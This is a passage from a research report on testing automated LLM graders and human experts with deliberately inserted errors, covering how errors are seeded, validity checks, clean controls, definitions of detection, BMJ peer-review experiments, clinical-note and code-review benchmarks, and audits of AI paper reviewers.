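The first two graders accepted more wrong answers when the working agreed with them. R1-distill, a small model, accepted most wrong answers whether or not the working agreed. The test probably understates the effect, because Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the value without redoing the steps that led to it. In the lease answer, that would produce "10,500 × 9/12 = 7,000", which could still be caught by checking the arithmetic. The database study carried its errors through more fully by running each altered query and having a model rewrite the answer from the new results.

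### Rules, models and people

Inserting errors with a fixed rule takes the least work and is the easiest method to check. The program used by Taşaltı and colleagues changed a number by one or two, swapped two digits or altered a single digit, so that each wrong number stayed close to the right one. But a rule like this can't produce a plausible misreading of a contract.

A language model can insert the errors, though its work needs checking. Farrow and colleagues used two models to check whether an error type suited an answer, since a dosage error, for example, requires a drug. Another model then made the change and listed what it had altered. A program checked that the list covered every difference between the two texts. A further model checked that the intended error was present and could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text was still fluent. Copies that failed were retried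 once, then discarded if they failed again. The last model's check may make the test slightly easier, because it keeps only errors that a language model can recognise, at least when told what to look for.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's errors are as good as an expert's. They tested TruthEval, an open-source toolkit that generates flawed answers and scores them for factual accuracy. TruthEval produces five versions of each answer. The first is a faithful paraphrase, and each of the next four changes more facts than the one before. In the last version, 80% of the facts are wrong, according to a web article by Gatti Pinheiro that is also called *Can We Trust the Judges?*

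For 20 questions, a human expert also wrote five versions. Two evaluators then compared the expert's version with the machine's at each level, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that better fitted the intended level, or accepted or rejected both. Leaving out the paraphrases, there were 80 pairs:

- In 27, at least one evaluator preferred the machine's version and neither preferred the expert's.
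- In 17, the reverse was true.
- In 2, the evaluators preferred opposite versions.
- In 34, neither had a preference.

The machine's average lead was therefore (27 − 17)/80, or 0.125. Gharsallah and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the machine's errors if the lower confidence bound on this lead was above −0.1, and the bound was 0.025. They also report that 85% of all 100 pairs were ties, but that figure includes pairs where one evaluator had a preference and the other accepted both versions.

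The result supports using a model to write errors into simple factual answers. It is weaker support for doing so in expert fields, because the questions were Google searches and the answers came mostly from Wikipedia. The evaluators also barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.11), and they judged how well an error fitted its level, not how hard it was to catch. In one published example, the model moved the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence to August 5, but the text still referred to the holiday as the Fourth of July and placed an earlier vote "two days earlier, on July 2". Like the inconsistent lease copy, this answer contradicts itself, so a grader can reject it without knowing any history.

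Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes create contradictions and others leave the core of the answer true. They also note that an earlier benchmark, BUMP, used human-written errors because models' errors were systematically different.

### When a seeded error is valid

A copy of an answer with an inserted error is a fair test only if the change is a fault by the grader's own criterion, is actually present in the text, and makes that particular answer worse.

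The criterion matters most when the grader uses a rubric. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe original. If no rubric item covers the dose, a grader that follows the rubric exactly should give both answers the same score, and the fault is in the rubric. Farrow and colleagues wanted to expose such gaps, so they inserted errors without looking at the criteria. A test of the grader itself needs an error that breaks a criterion the base answer met. Similarly, a grader told to check only the final figures would be right to pass the inconsistent lease copy.

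A more basic fault is that a seeded copy may not contain the intended error. Doddapaneni and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write their errors and found that it sometimes described an error correctly without putting it in the answer. The test then counts a sound answer as flawed. If one seeded copy in ten is like this, even a perfect grader will appear to detect only 90% of the errors.

A change can also alter the answer without making it worse. It might affect only a number in an aside, or replace one acceptable method with another. If the base answer was already wrong, the change could correct it. Taşaltı and colleagues altered numbers in the middle of some solutions but did not check by hand whether later steps used them, so some of those errors may have been trivial.

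Experts must judge whether an error meets this condition, and they may disagree. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examine 117 pairs of answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of their verdicts, the reviewers thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed on 69% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement concerned four error types, including invented evidence and overconfidence, which can mislead a patient without changing the recommended treatment. Without those four types, agreement rose to 84%. An invented study is a fault even if the treatment stays the same, so asking only whether an error would change treatment is too narrow a test for some errors.

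When an inserted change turns out to be harmless, reviewers can keep it as a control. In the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, graduate students sorted the changes into valid errors, invalid ones and changes that deserved no penalty. The last group served as controls, along with paraphrases written by another model. Of the study's 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contained errors and 516 were harmless.

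### A 32-point effect caused by broken answers

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test that failed because its "wrong" answers barely qualified as answers. The test, from July 2026, compared automated graders in Turkish and English. For each Turkish passage, a DeepSeek model wrote one answer that was faithful to the text and one that contradicted it, and three graders chose between them. One grader, GLM-5.2, had a selection score of about 0.64 on these items, compared with 0.96 on an established English set.

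Ballı's controlled experiment suggested that the 32-point gap came from an interaction between GLM and the model that wrote the answers. GLM scored 1.00 on items with answers by Gemini and 0.61 on items with answers by DeepSeek, which had written the original ones. The gap had first appeared with 50 items and remained with 500, where the 95% confidence interval for the Turkish score was 0.60 to 0.68. Before the experiment, GLM's training data had seemed a plausible explanation, because its developers had reported training an earlier model mainly on Chinese and English.

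Then he read twenty of the items. Most of DeepSeek's wrong answers began with the Turkish for "of course" and broke off after another word or two. Across the set, none of the wrong answers was usable, because 81% were cut-off openings like this, 12% repeated the correct answer word for word, and the rest were other fragments.

The cause was a setting that limited replies to five tokens, which was enough for a grader to reply "A" or "B" but not for DeepSeek to write a sentence. Gemini's answers came through a different part of the program, which had no such limit. After Ballı raised the limit for writing and told the model to leave out introductory phrases, 98.8% of the wrong answers were usable. GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose to 1.00, and the effect disappeared.

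The earlier checks had missed the fault because they all relied on the graders' verdicts. A larger sample contained more of the same broken items, and switching to Gemini replaced them with intact ones. Ballı had come close to finding the fault when he noticed that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but he treated the shortness of DeepSeek's answers as part of the explanation.

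He now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any result. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the number needed to find at least one with probability *C* is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To be 99% sure of seeing at least one faulty item, a reviewer has to read 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items will therefore probably reveal a widespread fault like this one, but it would miss a fault that affects 5% of items about a third of the time.

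Ballı also argues that errors made by a fixed rule are easier to audit, because a program can compare each copy with its original. He took 50 Turkish sentences and changed the first number in all but 20, which he deliberately left unchanged, and a simple comparison of the texts identified all 20. However, that comparison finds only copies that are identical to the original, so it would have caught the 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers that repeated the correct one but missed the cut-off openings. A stronger check applies the intended edit to the original again and tests whether the result matches the copy exactly.

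### Controls and concealment

Clean controls, which contain no inserted error, can completely change how a result looks. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a grader checked clinical notes for material placed in the wrong section. It located the planted error in all 126 flawed notes, but it also flagged 28 of the 40 clean ones. It marked an average of 1.68 sentences in a flawed note and 1.60 in a clean one, so its output was almost useless for telling them apart.

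Unchanged copies can't expose every shortcut a grader might take. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a later one has replaced. A grader could catch all such errors by objecting to every old document. So they also asked each question about an earlier date, when the old standard was still in force and the same answer was right. In another control, a newer document had updated the cited one without replacing it. In a pilot, the questions about earlier dates showed that one model flagged nearly every old citation regardless of date.

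A grader can also spot seeded errors by their style. If a model writes the wrong answers and people write the right ones, the grader might separate them by length or tone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which used financial and scientific questions, therefore added correct answers in the same style as the wrong ones. Taşaltı and colleagues had a similar problem when they deleted the last quarter of a solution and reattached its final answer. This left a visible break before the answer, so a grader could reject the copy without following the mathematics.

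The grader's prompt should not reveal the test either. In the clinical-notes study, the prompt named the type of error to look for, which makes the task easier than ordinary grading. *DeepFact* (2026) hid its known errors among genuine claims that human experts were checking, and the same method works for automated graders. Each copy should go to the grader in a separate request, because showing two together reveals where they differ.

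### What counts as catching an error

Suppose a grader gives the clean lease copy 88 points out of 100 and the carried-through copy 82, which is still a pass, and comments that the number of months may need checking. This counts as detecting the error if the grader only has to lower the score, but not if it has to fail the answer. If it has to name the error, it has more or less done so, and if it has to choose between the two copies, it would probably pick the clean one.

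Doddapaneni and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo as a grader in several ways. The model is old, but the figures show how much the definition matters. The last column gives the share of harmless changes that the grader wrongly treated as making a difference.

| What counts as detection | Factual errors detected | False alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score changes, no rubric | 46% | 29% |
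| Score changes, with a rubric | 27% | 4% |
| Grader prefers the original | 58% | 28% |
| Less than a perfect score, with the original as reference | 89% | 37% |

The grader detects fewer errors with the rubric, but it also raises fewer false alarms. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate gives 23 points with the rubric and 17 without it. This comparison is rough because the harmless changes also covered answers to other kinds of question. The last definition especially favors a harsh grader. Under it, Llama 3 70B detected 99% of the factual errors, but it also gave less than a perfect score to 87% of the harmless rewordings.

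A test is stricter if the grader must name the error. In a side study of Indian solar-power rules, Shah and colleagues scored the same replies in two ways. When any objection to a flawed answer counted, Qwen2.5 14B caught 62% of the errors and Gemma 4 26B caught 76%. When the grader had to object that the cited clause was no longer in force, Qwen caught 33% and Gemma 24%, reversing their order. The answer key failed the team's own quality checks, so these results are better evidence of the scoring rule's effect than of the graders' skill. It is also difficult to judge whether a grader has given the right reason. In a check of 50 replies, a person and the scoring program agreed on only 35.

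A grader can flag an error and still pass the answer. In the database study, the grader flagged 58 of 60 planted errors in which the query calculated the wrong kind of total or average, but 11 of those 58 answers passed anyway. The error lowered only one part of a weighted score, and the other parts kept the total high enough to pass. For a system meant to block bad answers, those 11 count as misses.

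A test can also count an error as caught only if the grader locates it. *EngTrace* required the grader to flag the altered step and not flag the same step in its original form, so the original served as a control for every verdict. Requiring the exact step can be too strict, because *C2-Faith* (2026) found that graders often identified the right part of an argument without picking the right step. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human graders, asked people to locate the error and then choose its type from five options, three of which were never correct. Someone with only a vague suspicion was unlikely to get both right.

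The best definition of detection depends on how people will use the grader. A grader that approves single answers has to fail the flawed ones, while one that ranks models may only need to score them lower. Researchers should choose the definition before seeing the results, since the same replies can give very different detection rates under different definitions. They should also decide in advance how to count a reply with no readable verdict. Shah and colleagues counted it as a miss on a flawed answer and a false alarm on a sound one, so a grader could not improve its results by failing to give a verdict.

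### The Judge Reliability Harness

Researchers don't have to build all of this from scratch. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present an open-source program from the research organisation RAND. It takes a set of answers with known marks and generates several kinds of test:

- a rewritten answer that clearly breaks the rubric
- the same text with different spacing or indentation
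- a paraphrase
- longer and shorter versions with the same content
- exact repeats
- new answers written to deserve each possible mark

A person can accept, edit or reject each item before the grader sees it. Only the first kind is a seeded error in the sense used here, and it is a coarse one because it reverses the verdict on the whole answer. Most of the others are harmless changes that should not affect the mark. Another language model confirms the mark for answers written to deserve a given mark, so that test partly measures agreement between two models.

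In the team's trials, the human reviewer accepted the altered short answers and school essays without edits. But among records of multi-step work by AI agents, 14 of the 16 that the program had altered to break the rubric needed further changes. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety restrictions of the model that made the alterations, since those tasks involved harmful requests.

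They conclude that changes in layout disturb graders more than changes in wording, but the essay results only weakly support this. Four graders marked ten essays from 1 to 6. On average, they gave the expected mark to 35%, 40% and 52.5% of the essays after three kinds of layout change, and to 60% after paraphrasing. When the essays were repeated unchanged, they gave it to only 37.5%. Because the graders missed the expected mark on most of the unaltered essays, the low rates after the layout changes are little evidence that layout was the cause. With only ten essays, a single essay changes a grader's result by ten percentage points.

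## How many inserted errors do human experts find?

A grader that catches 60% of inserted errors is weak if experts catch nearly all of them, but strong if they catch a third. Much of the evidence on experts comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers since the 1990s to test peer reviewers, the outside specialists who assess a paper before publication. More recent studies have given people and language models the same kinds of flawed text.

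### Peer reviewers at the BMJ

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Smith (1997), then the journal's editor, reported in an editorial, *Peer review*, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

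The BMJ then ran a larger trial, mainly to learn whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about randomised trials. Reviewers had three weeks per paper and the journal's standard guidance. They were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later reported the averages for the 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*.

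| Test paper | Major errors found, out of 9 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The slight rise doesn't show that reviewers improved with practice, because some received training after the first paper and weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Reviewers who later left the trial found an average of 2.11 major errors in the first paper, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

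Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Roughly two-thirds of reviewers nevertheless recommended rejecting the first paper, which Schroter and colleagues considered the appropriate response to such poor work. The detection rate was therefore about 67% if detection means recommending rejection, but 29% if it means naming individual major errors. No reviewer received an unaltered version, so we don't know how many would have rejected the original too (the false-alarm rate).

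### Training helps a little

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught package, and a third had no training. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-taught group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the three groups found 3.18, 3.37 and 2.71. The difference between the trained and untrained groups on the third paper was no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons.

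A 2023 review by the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, summarised in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, covers ten trials, only one of which measured error detection. In that trial of 418 reviewers, those with training found 3.25 of nine errors on average, and those without found 2.7. These figures match the third BMJ paper so closely that they almost certainly come from the same trial, so the review doesn't independently confirm the benefit of training.

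Longer support may not help much either. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017), trainee neurologists reviewed a series of papers with ten planted errors each. Those who discussed their reviews with a mentor wrote reviews of about the same quality as those who didn't. But the trial was small, and only 44 of the 78 trainees reviewed the final paper.

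### Why reviewers report so few errors

Some reviewers probably noticed more errors than they reported, since their job is to advise an editor and two fatal flaws are enough to justify rejection. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Smith recounts that the academic Trisha Greenhalgh took part in one of the BMJ studies, saw many errors and described only three. She was sure that many others had done the same, but Smith doubts it. The results suggest that stopping early is only part of the explanation. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and they can't have stopped because they had already found enough to justify rejecting the paper.

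Lack of time is another likely reason that reviewers miss errors. Drozdz and Ladomery (2024) note in *The Peer Review Process* that reviewing is almost always unpaid and competes with researchers' own work. The artificial setting probably mattered less. One of Godlee's five groups did not know it was in a study. Godlee combined its results with those of a group that knew but was otherwise treated the same, and reviewers in the two groups found an average of 1.9 weaknesses, about the same as the other reviewers.

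People can miss errors even when asked to look for them. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which researchers told 260 readers to look for discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial, and the readers missed 95% of the 39 it contained. These were natural errors, so the low detection rate wasn't due to how they had been planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that peer reviewers also found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

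Experts may also read more critically when they dislike a conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest for science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers assessed a trial report that existed in two versions. The methods were identical, but one version had a positive result and the other showed no difference. Reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version. An expert grading a model's answer might similarly check the working less carefully when the final figure looks right.

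The BMJ's 29% therefore can't be compared fairly with the detection rate of a grader that has to judge a short answer with one inserted error. Each reviewer had a whole paper with 14 errors and no instruction to list them all. A fair comparison would give people and models the same texts and instructions, apply one definition of detection to both, and count false alarms.

### Doctors and models on clinical notes

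*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a comparison. Each of its 3,848 clinical texts contains either no error or exactly one. The researchers made most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing a right or wrong answer option into the patient's story. For a newborn with an injured collarbone, for example, the right next step is to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt, and the wrong options include surgery and a splint. The other 488 texts are real hospital notes. Medical students inserted errors into half of them. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could sometimes catch it without specialist knowledge.

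Two doctors checked 569 of the 925 texts in the test set. They had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, which sentence it was in. The table compares the doctors with the two models that best judged whether a text contained an error.

| | Right about whether there is an error | Right about the sentence, or about there being no error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 80% | 66% |
| Doctor 2 | 72% | 67% |
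| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 69% | 60% |

These figures are accuracies, so someone who reported an error in every text would score 51%. We can still work out a minimum detection rate from them. If the doctors' texts had the same mix of flawed and correct texts as the full test set, Doctor 1 must have flagged at least 60% of the flawed texts and Doctor 2 at least 45%. Those minimums apply if neither doctor raised any false alarms. If they did raise some, they must have caught more of the flawed texts. Both doctors therefore did better than the BMJ reviewers, as one would expect, because they had to look for a single error in a short text.

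The doctors' lead over the models depends on what counts as detecting an error. Doctor 1's score drops by 14 points if the doctor must also identify the sentence containing the error. The whole drop comes from the flawed texts, about a quarter of them, in which Doctor 1 reported an error but chose the wrong sentence. On this stricter measure, both doctors were level with Claude.

Some of the doctors' apparent misses may also be defensible. An exam asks for the most appropriate next step, and a practising doctor might consider the second-best option acceptable.

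The models in this comparison are two years old and far weaker than current ones, so it doesn't show whether doctors are still ahead. Two doctors are also too few to establish how well doctors in general perform, especially when their scores differ by eight points. Researchers still use the benchmark and its human results. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) cited the human results as evidence that doctors correct errors better than models do. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a newer collection, MedErrBench, with 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic.

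### Programmers and models on the same bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model they had trained to criticise answers, both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each item.

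The bugs should have been harder for models to find, because the team asked the contractors to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but ChatGPT did not and still beat the contractors.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' results. Most importantly, the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The researchers add that better human reviewers surely exist, although these contractors were representative of the people whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

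The models detected more bugs than the contractors did, but they also reported trivial or non-existent problems much more often, and a longer list of reported problems is more likely to include the real bug. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer non-existent ones.

OpenAI has since started using automated review routinely. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can read an entire codebase and run the code. They accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This indicates that the comments are often useful, but it doesn't show what share of bugs the tool catches, or how many a person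 would have caught in the same code.

### Experts checking a grader's scores

Experts can review an automated grader's scores instead of grading every answer themselves. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well this works with a grader of teaching videos. Twelve people with a degree and teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They then saw the grader's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the grader's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the grader could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the changes.

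The final analysis covers 26 planted errors. An expert caught one by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Size of the planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All | 44% |

The experts also objected to 10% of the scores that the researchers considered correct. They caught 51% of the inserted scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. They even missed 45% of the four-point errors, which replace the lowest possible score with the highest or the reverse.

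Some of these misses may reflect differences of opinion, since the experts' scores agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38). Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out planted errors on which the experts had no clear consensus. The experts had scored each video before seeing the grader's score, an advantage that a reviewer in practice may lack.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the grader's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Experts should usually keep their own score when the grader's is wrong, so the low rate of revision isn't a failure in itself. Of the roughly 65 revisions they made in response to planted errors, only about 11 moved towards the planted score and away from the right one. The greater danger is a workflow in which the grader's score stands unless an expert objects, because these experts would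 have let more than half of the planted errors stand.

### When the experts' verdicts are the standard

One video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of meiosis, although replication happens before meiosis begins. The grader flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Measuring the grader by its agreement with those experts would have counted its correct objection as a mistake.

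Such misses can badly distort a grader's results. Suppose 100 of 200 answers are flawed, and an expert rejects 70 of the flawed answers and 10 of the sound ones. A grader rejects 90% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the expert's.

| | Expert rejects (80) | Expert passes (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers the grader rejects | 63 | 27 |
| Sound answers the grader rejects | 1 | 9 |
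| Total rejected by the grader | 64 | 36 |

Measured against the expert, the grader has a detection rate of 80% (64/80) and a false-alarm rate of 30% (36/120). Both are worse than its true rates, and 27 of its 36 apparent false alarms are real errors that the expert missed. If the grader and the expert tended to miss the same errors, the grader would instead look better than it is.

Adding experts helps only if researchers combine their findings sensibly. If three experts each independently have a 30% chance of spotting an error, at least one will spot it 66% of the time, but at least two will spot it only 22% of the time. A majority vote would therefore detect fewer errors than a single expert. It is better to collect every fault that any expert reports and have someone check each one.

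McAleese and colleagues found signs that a second contractor sometimes misses the same faults as the first. When a second contractor rated, without help, ChatGPT answers that another had rated flawless, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. When the second contractor also saw a CriticGPT comment about an alleged problem, 24% did. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a persuasive but wrong comment could have influenced some contractors.

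Researchers can measure experts' misses by mixing seeded errors and clean controls into the answers they grade, as *DeepFact* did with its known errors. If the experts' detection rate is *d*, their false-alarm rate is *f*, and they reject a share *r* of the ordinary answers, the estimated share of those answers that are really flawed is

(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the example, the expert rejects 80 of the 200 answers, so the estimate is (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1), or 50%, which is correct. Without the correction, the estimate would be 40%. The correction works only if experts find inserted errors about as easily as natural ones.

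## How many inserted errors do automated graders find?

In the most thorough test so far, published in November 2026, detection rates ranged from about 1% to 81%. The model made the largest difference, but the instructions and the kind of error also mattered. Most systems were good at spotting contradictory numbers but poor at noticing when a cited source didn't support a claim.

### An early result of about half

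One early test was FBI, the 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues. Its errors fell into 22 categories, from misspellings and events in the wrong order to wrong formulas and ignored instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer on its own, it scored about 52% of the flawed answers lower than the originals. When it compared a flawed answer with the original, it chose the original about 51% of the time with the best prompt. When it had the original as a reference answer, it gave less than full marks to 79% of the flawed answers. The reference also increased false alarms, but by much less than it increased detection.

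Without a reference, GPT-4-Turbo caught 75% of reasoning errors, such as miscalculations, but only 43% of writing errors. Adding a rubric lowered its overall detection rate to 33%. This may be partly because the rubric prompts used a scale of 1 to 3, on which a small error may not justify losing a whole point. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. The grader also sometimes named an error in its comments without deducting points, but counting those cases as detections improved the results only a little.

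### Errors in 30 new papers

Two years later, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Half of the preprints were in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The preprints appeared online after the tested models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the originals. The tested systems wrote referee's reports listing each paper's faults, which is like grading without giving a mark.

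Each system reviewed one clean copy and three altered copies of every paper. An altered copy normally contained four errors, one of each type, at one of three levels of severity. The table gives examples of the lowest and highest levels.

| Type | Subtle | Blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A result quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
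| Numbers | A ratio of 0.34 becomes 0.35, but only in the abstract | 40% of models are impossible and the other 75% are acceptable |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A similar but wrong formula replaces a standard one |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The abstract contradicts the results |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the errors for astrophysics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for machine learning. A program checked that each edit changed the text, left the citation labels alone and produced a readable document. But no expert confirmed that every change was a mistake, and some are debatable. In one, the model added that certain antenna spacings had performed badly in "preliminary checks", which the paper doesn't report anywhere else. Many human referees would let this unsupported remark pass.

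Three general-purpose models reviewed the papers in a single request. Claude Opus 4.7 also reviewed them in Claude Code, a program that lets it run code, read files and download papers. Zubeldia and colleagues tried three prompts: one sentence asking for a referee's report, a 471-word list of what to check, and 5,946 words of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of inserted errors found, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

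| Reviewer | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% / 64% | 69% / 76% | 61% / 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% / 44% | 53% / 66% | 53% / 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% / 11% | 21% / 49% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 29% / 34% | 53% / 67% | 61% / 73% |

With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini's in both fields. One model's detection rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both are among the leading models of their time. The margins of error on these totals are mostly between 5 and 9 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

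The team also tested its own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with programs that check formulas, calculations and cited papers. It found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online service, found 41% in astrophysics, the only field the team tested it in. Two much smaller models that other researchers had trained to review papers found between 1% and 3%, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. They may have learned to write like reviewers without learning to find errors, though their small size could also explain the result.

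Newer models would probably find more of the inserted errors. We can't tell from this study whether the systems outperform human experts, because no people reviewed the altered papers. The BMJ reviewers' rate of about 30% came from different papers and a different task.

### Contradictions are easier to find than false citations

Detection rates depended heavily on the type of error. The next table shows the rates for subtle, clear and blatant errors, in that order, averaged over all the systems except the two small ones.

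| Type | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

Catching many of the number errors takes proofreading more than expertise, as with the inconsistent copy of Abigail's lease answer. For example, one paper reports that a new method takes four minutes, about 200 times faster than one that took 13 hours. The altered copy changes four minutes to six, and dividing 13 hours by 200 is enough to show that this is wrong.

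Blatant errors were easier to find than subtle ones in every row, but clear errors, the middle level, didn't always fall in between. Among general errors, the subtle ones were mostly typing and formatting slips, which do little harm but are easy to see. The clear ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results, which matter more but are harder to notice. How much an error matters is separate from how hard it is to find, so a test that labels errors by only one of these can mislead.

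The systems behind these averages differed widely. The three strongest found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while Gemini with the one-sentence prompt missed most errors of every type.

### Looking up the source

Catching a misreported citation requires knowing what the cited work says or looking it up. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, and none of the other 11 systems in the main comparison found more than 27%. Skepthical was also the only system that always downloaded cited papers and compared them with the claims. Claude Code could have done this, and its long instructions included checking citations, but according to its logs it never downloaded a cited paper.

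In machine learning, Skepthical's advantage disappeared. It found 53% of the citation errors, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 58% with the long instructions and no access to the sources. This is partly because familiarity with the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that this difference explains only about a quarter of the single models' improvement from astrophysics to machine learning. The rest probably reflects the models' better knowledge of machine-learning papers. These estimates are rough because they depend on a single attempt by Claude to sort the errors.

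Even Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors. It checks only the claims it selects from a paper, up to ten at first and later up to three more that look suspicious. In astrophysics, it most often missed an error because it never selected the altered claim. Checking every citation should therefore help, but it would cost more and could produce more false alarms.

### Running code

Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the same papers with the same prompts, both with and without Claude Code, which makes it a fairly clean test of whether tools help. With the long instructions, the tools raised the share of number errors it found in astrophysics papers from 79% to 91%, and the share of mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. They made no clear difference in machine learning, where the papers were shorter and had fewer equations.

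With the one-sentence prompt, Claude found fewer errors in Claude Code than without it. In the astrophysics runs, it read the paper and replied without writing any code. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs. Access to tools only helps if the grader uses them, so anyone testing such a system should check its logs as well as its results.

Automatic checks also contributed less to Skepthical's results than its design might suggest. Its mathematics section identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors Skepthical found in astrophysics, and models reading the whole paper found most of the others. Zubeldia and colleagues argue that checks by a program are still useful because other people can repeat and inspect them.

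Combining different systems can catch more errors. Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions were among the best systems in astrophysics, and their detections of citation and number errors overlapped barely more than expected by chance. If their detections were fully independent, using both would catch about 61% of the citation errors and 98% of the number errors, but it would also produce more false alarms than using either one alone.

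### False alarms and longer instructions

Zubeldia and colleagues define the false-alarm rate differently from the rest of this report. They take the faults that a system reports in the clean papers and calculate the share that are clearly false. A system that reports many faults can therefore have a low rate and still raise many false alarms. The rate can also rise while the number of false alarms falls. In machine learning, for example, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9 but cut its total reported faults from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

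Most systems had rates below 10% in the main comparison. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the larger systems, 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% of general objections.

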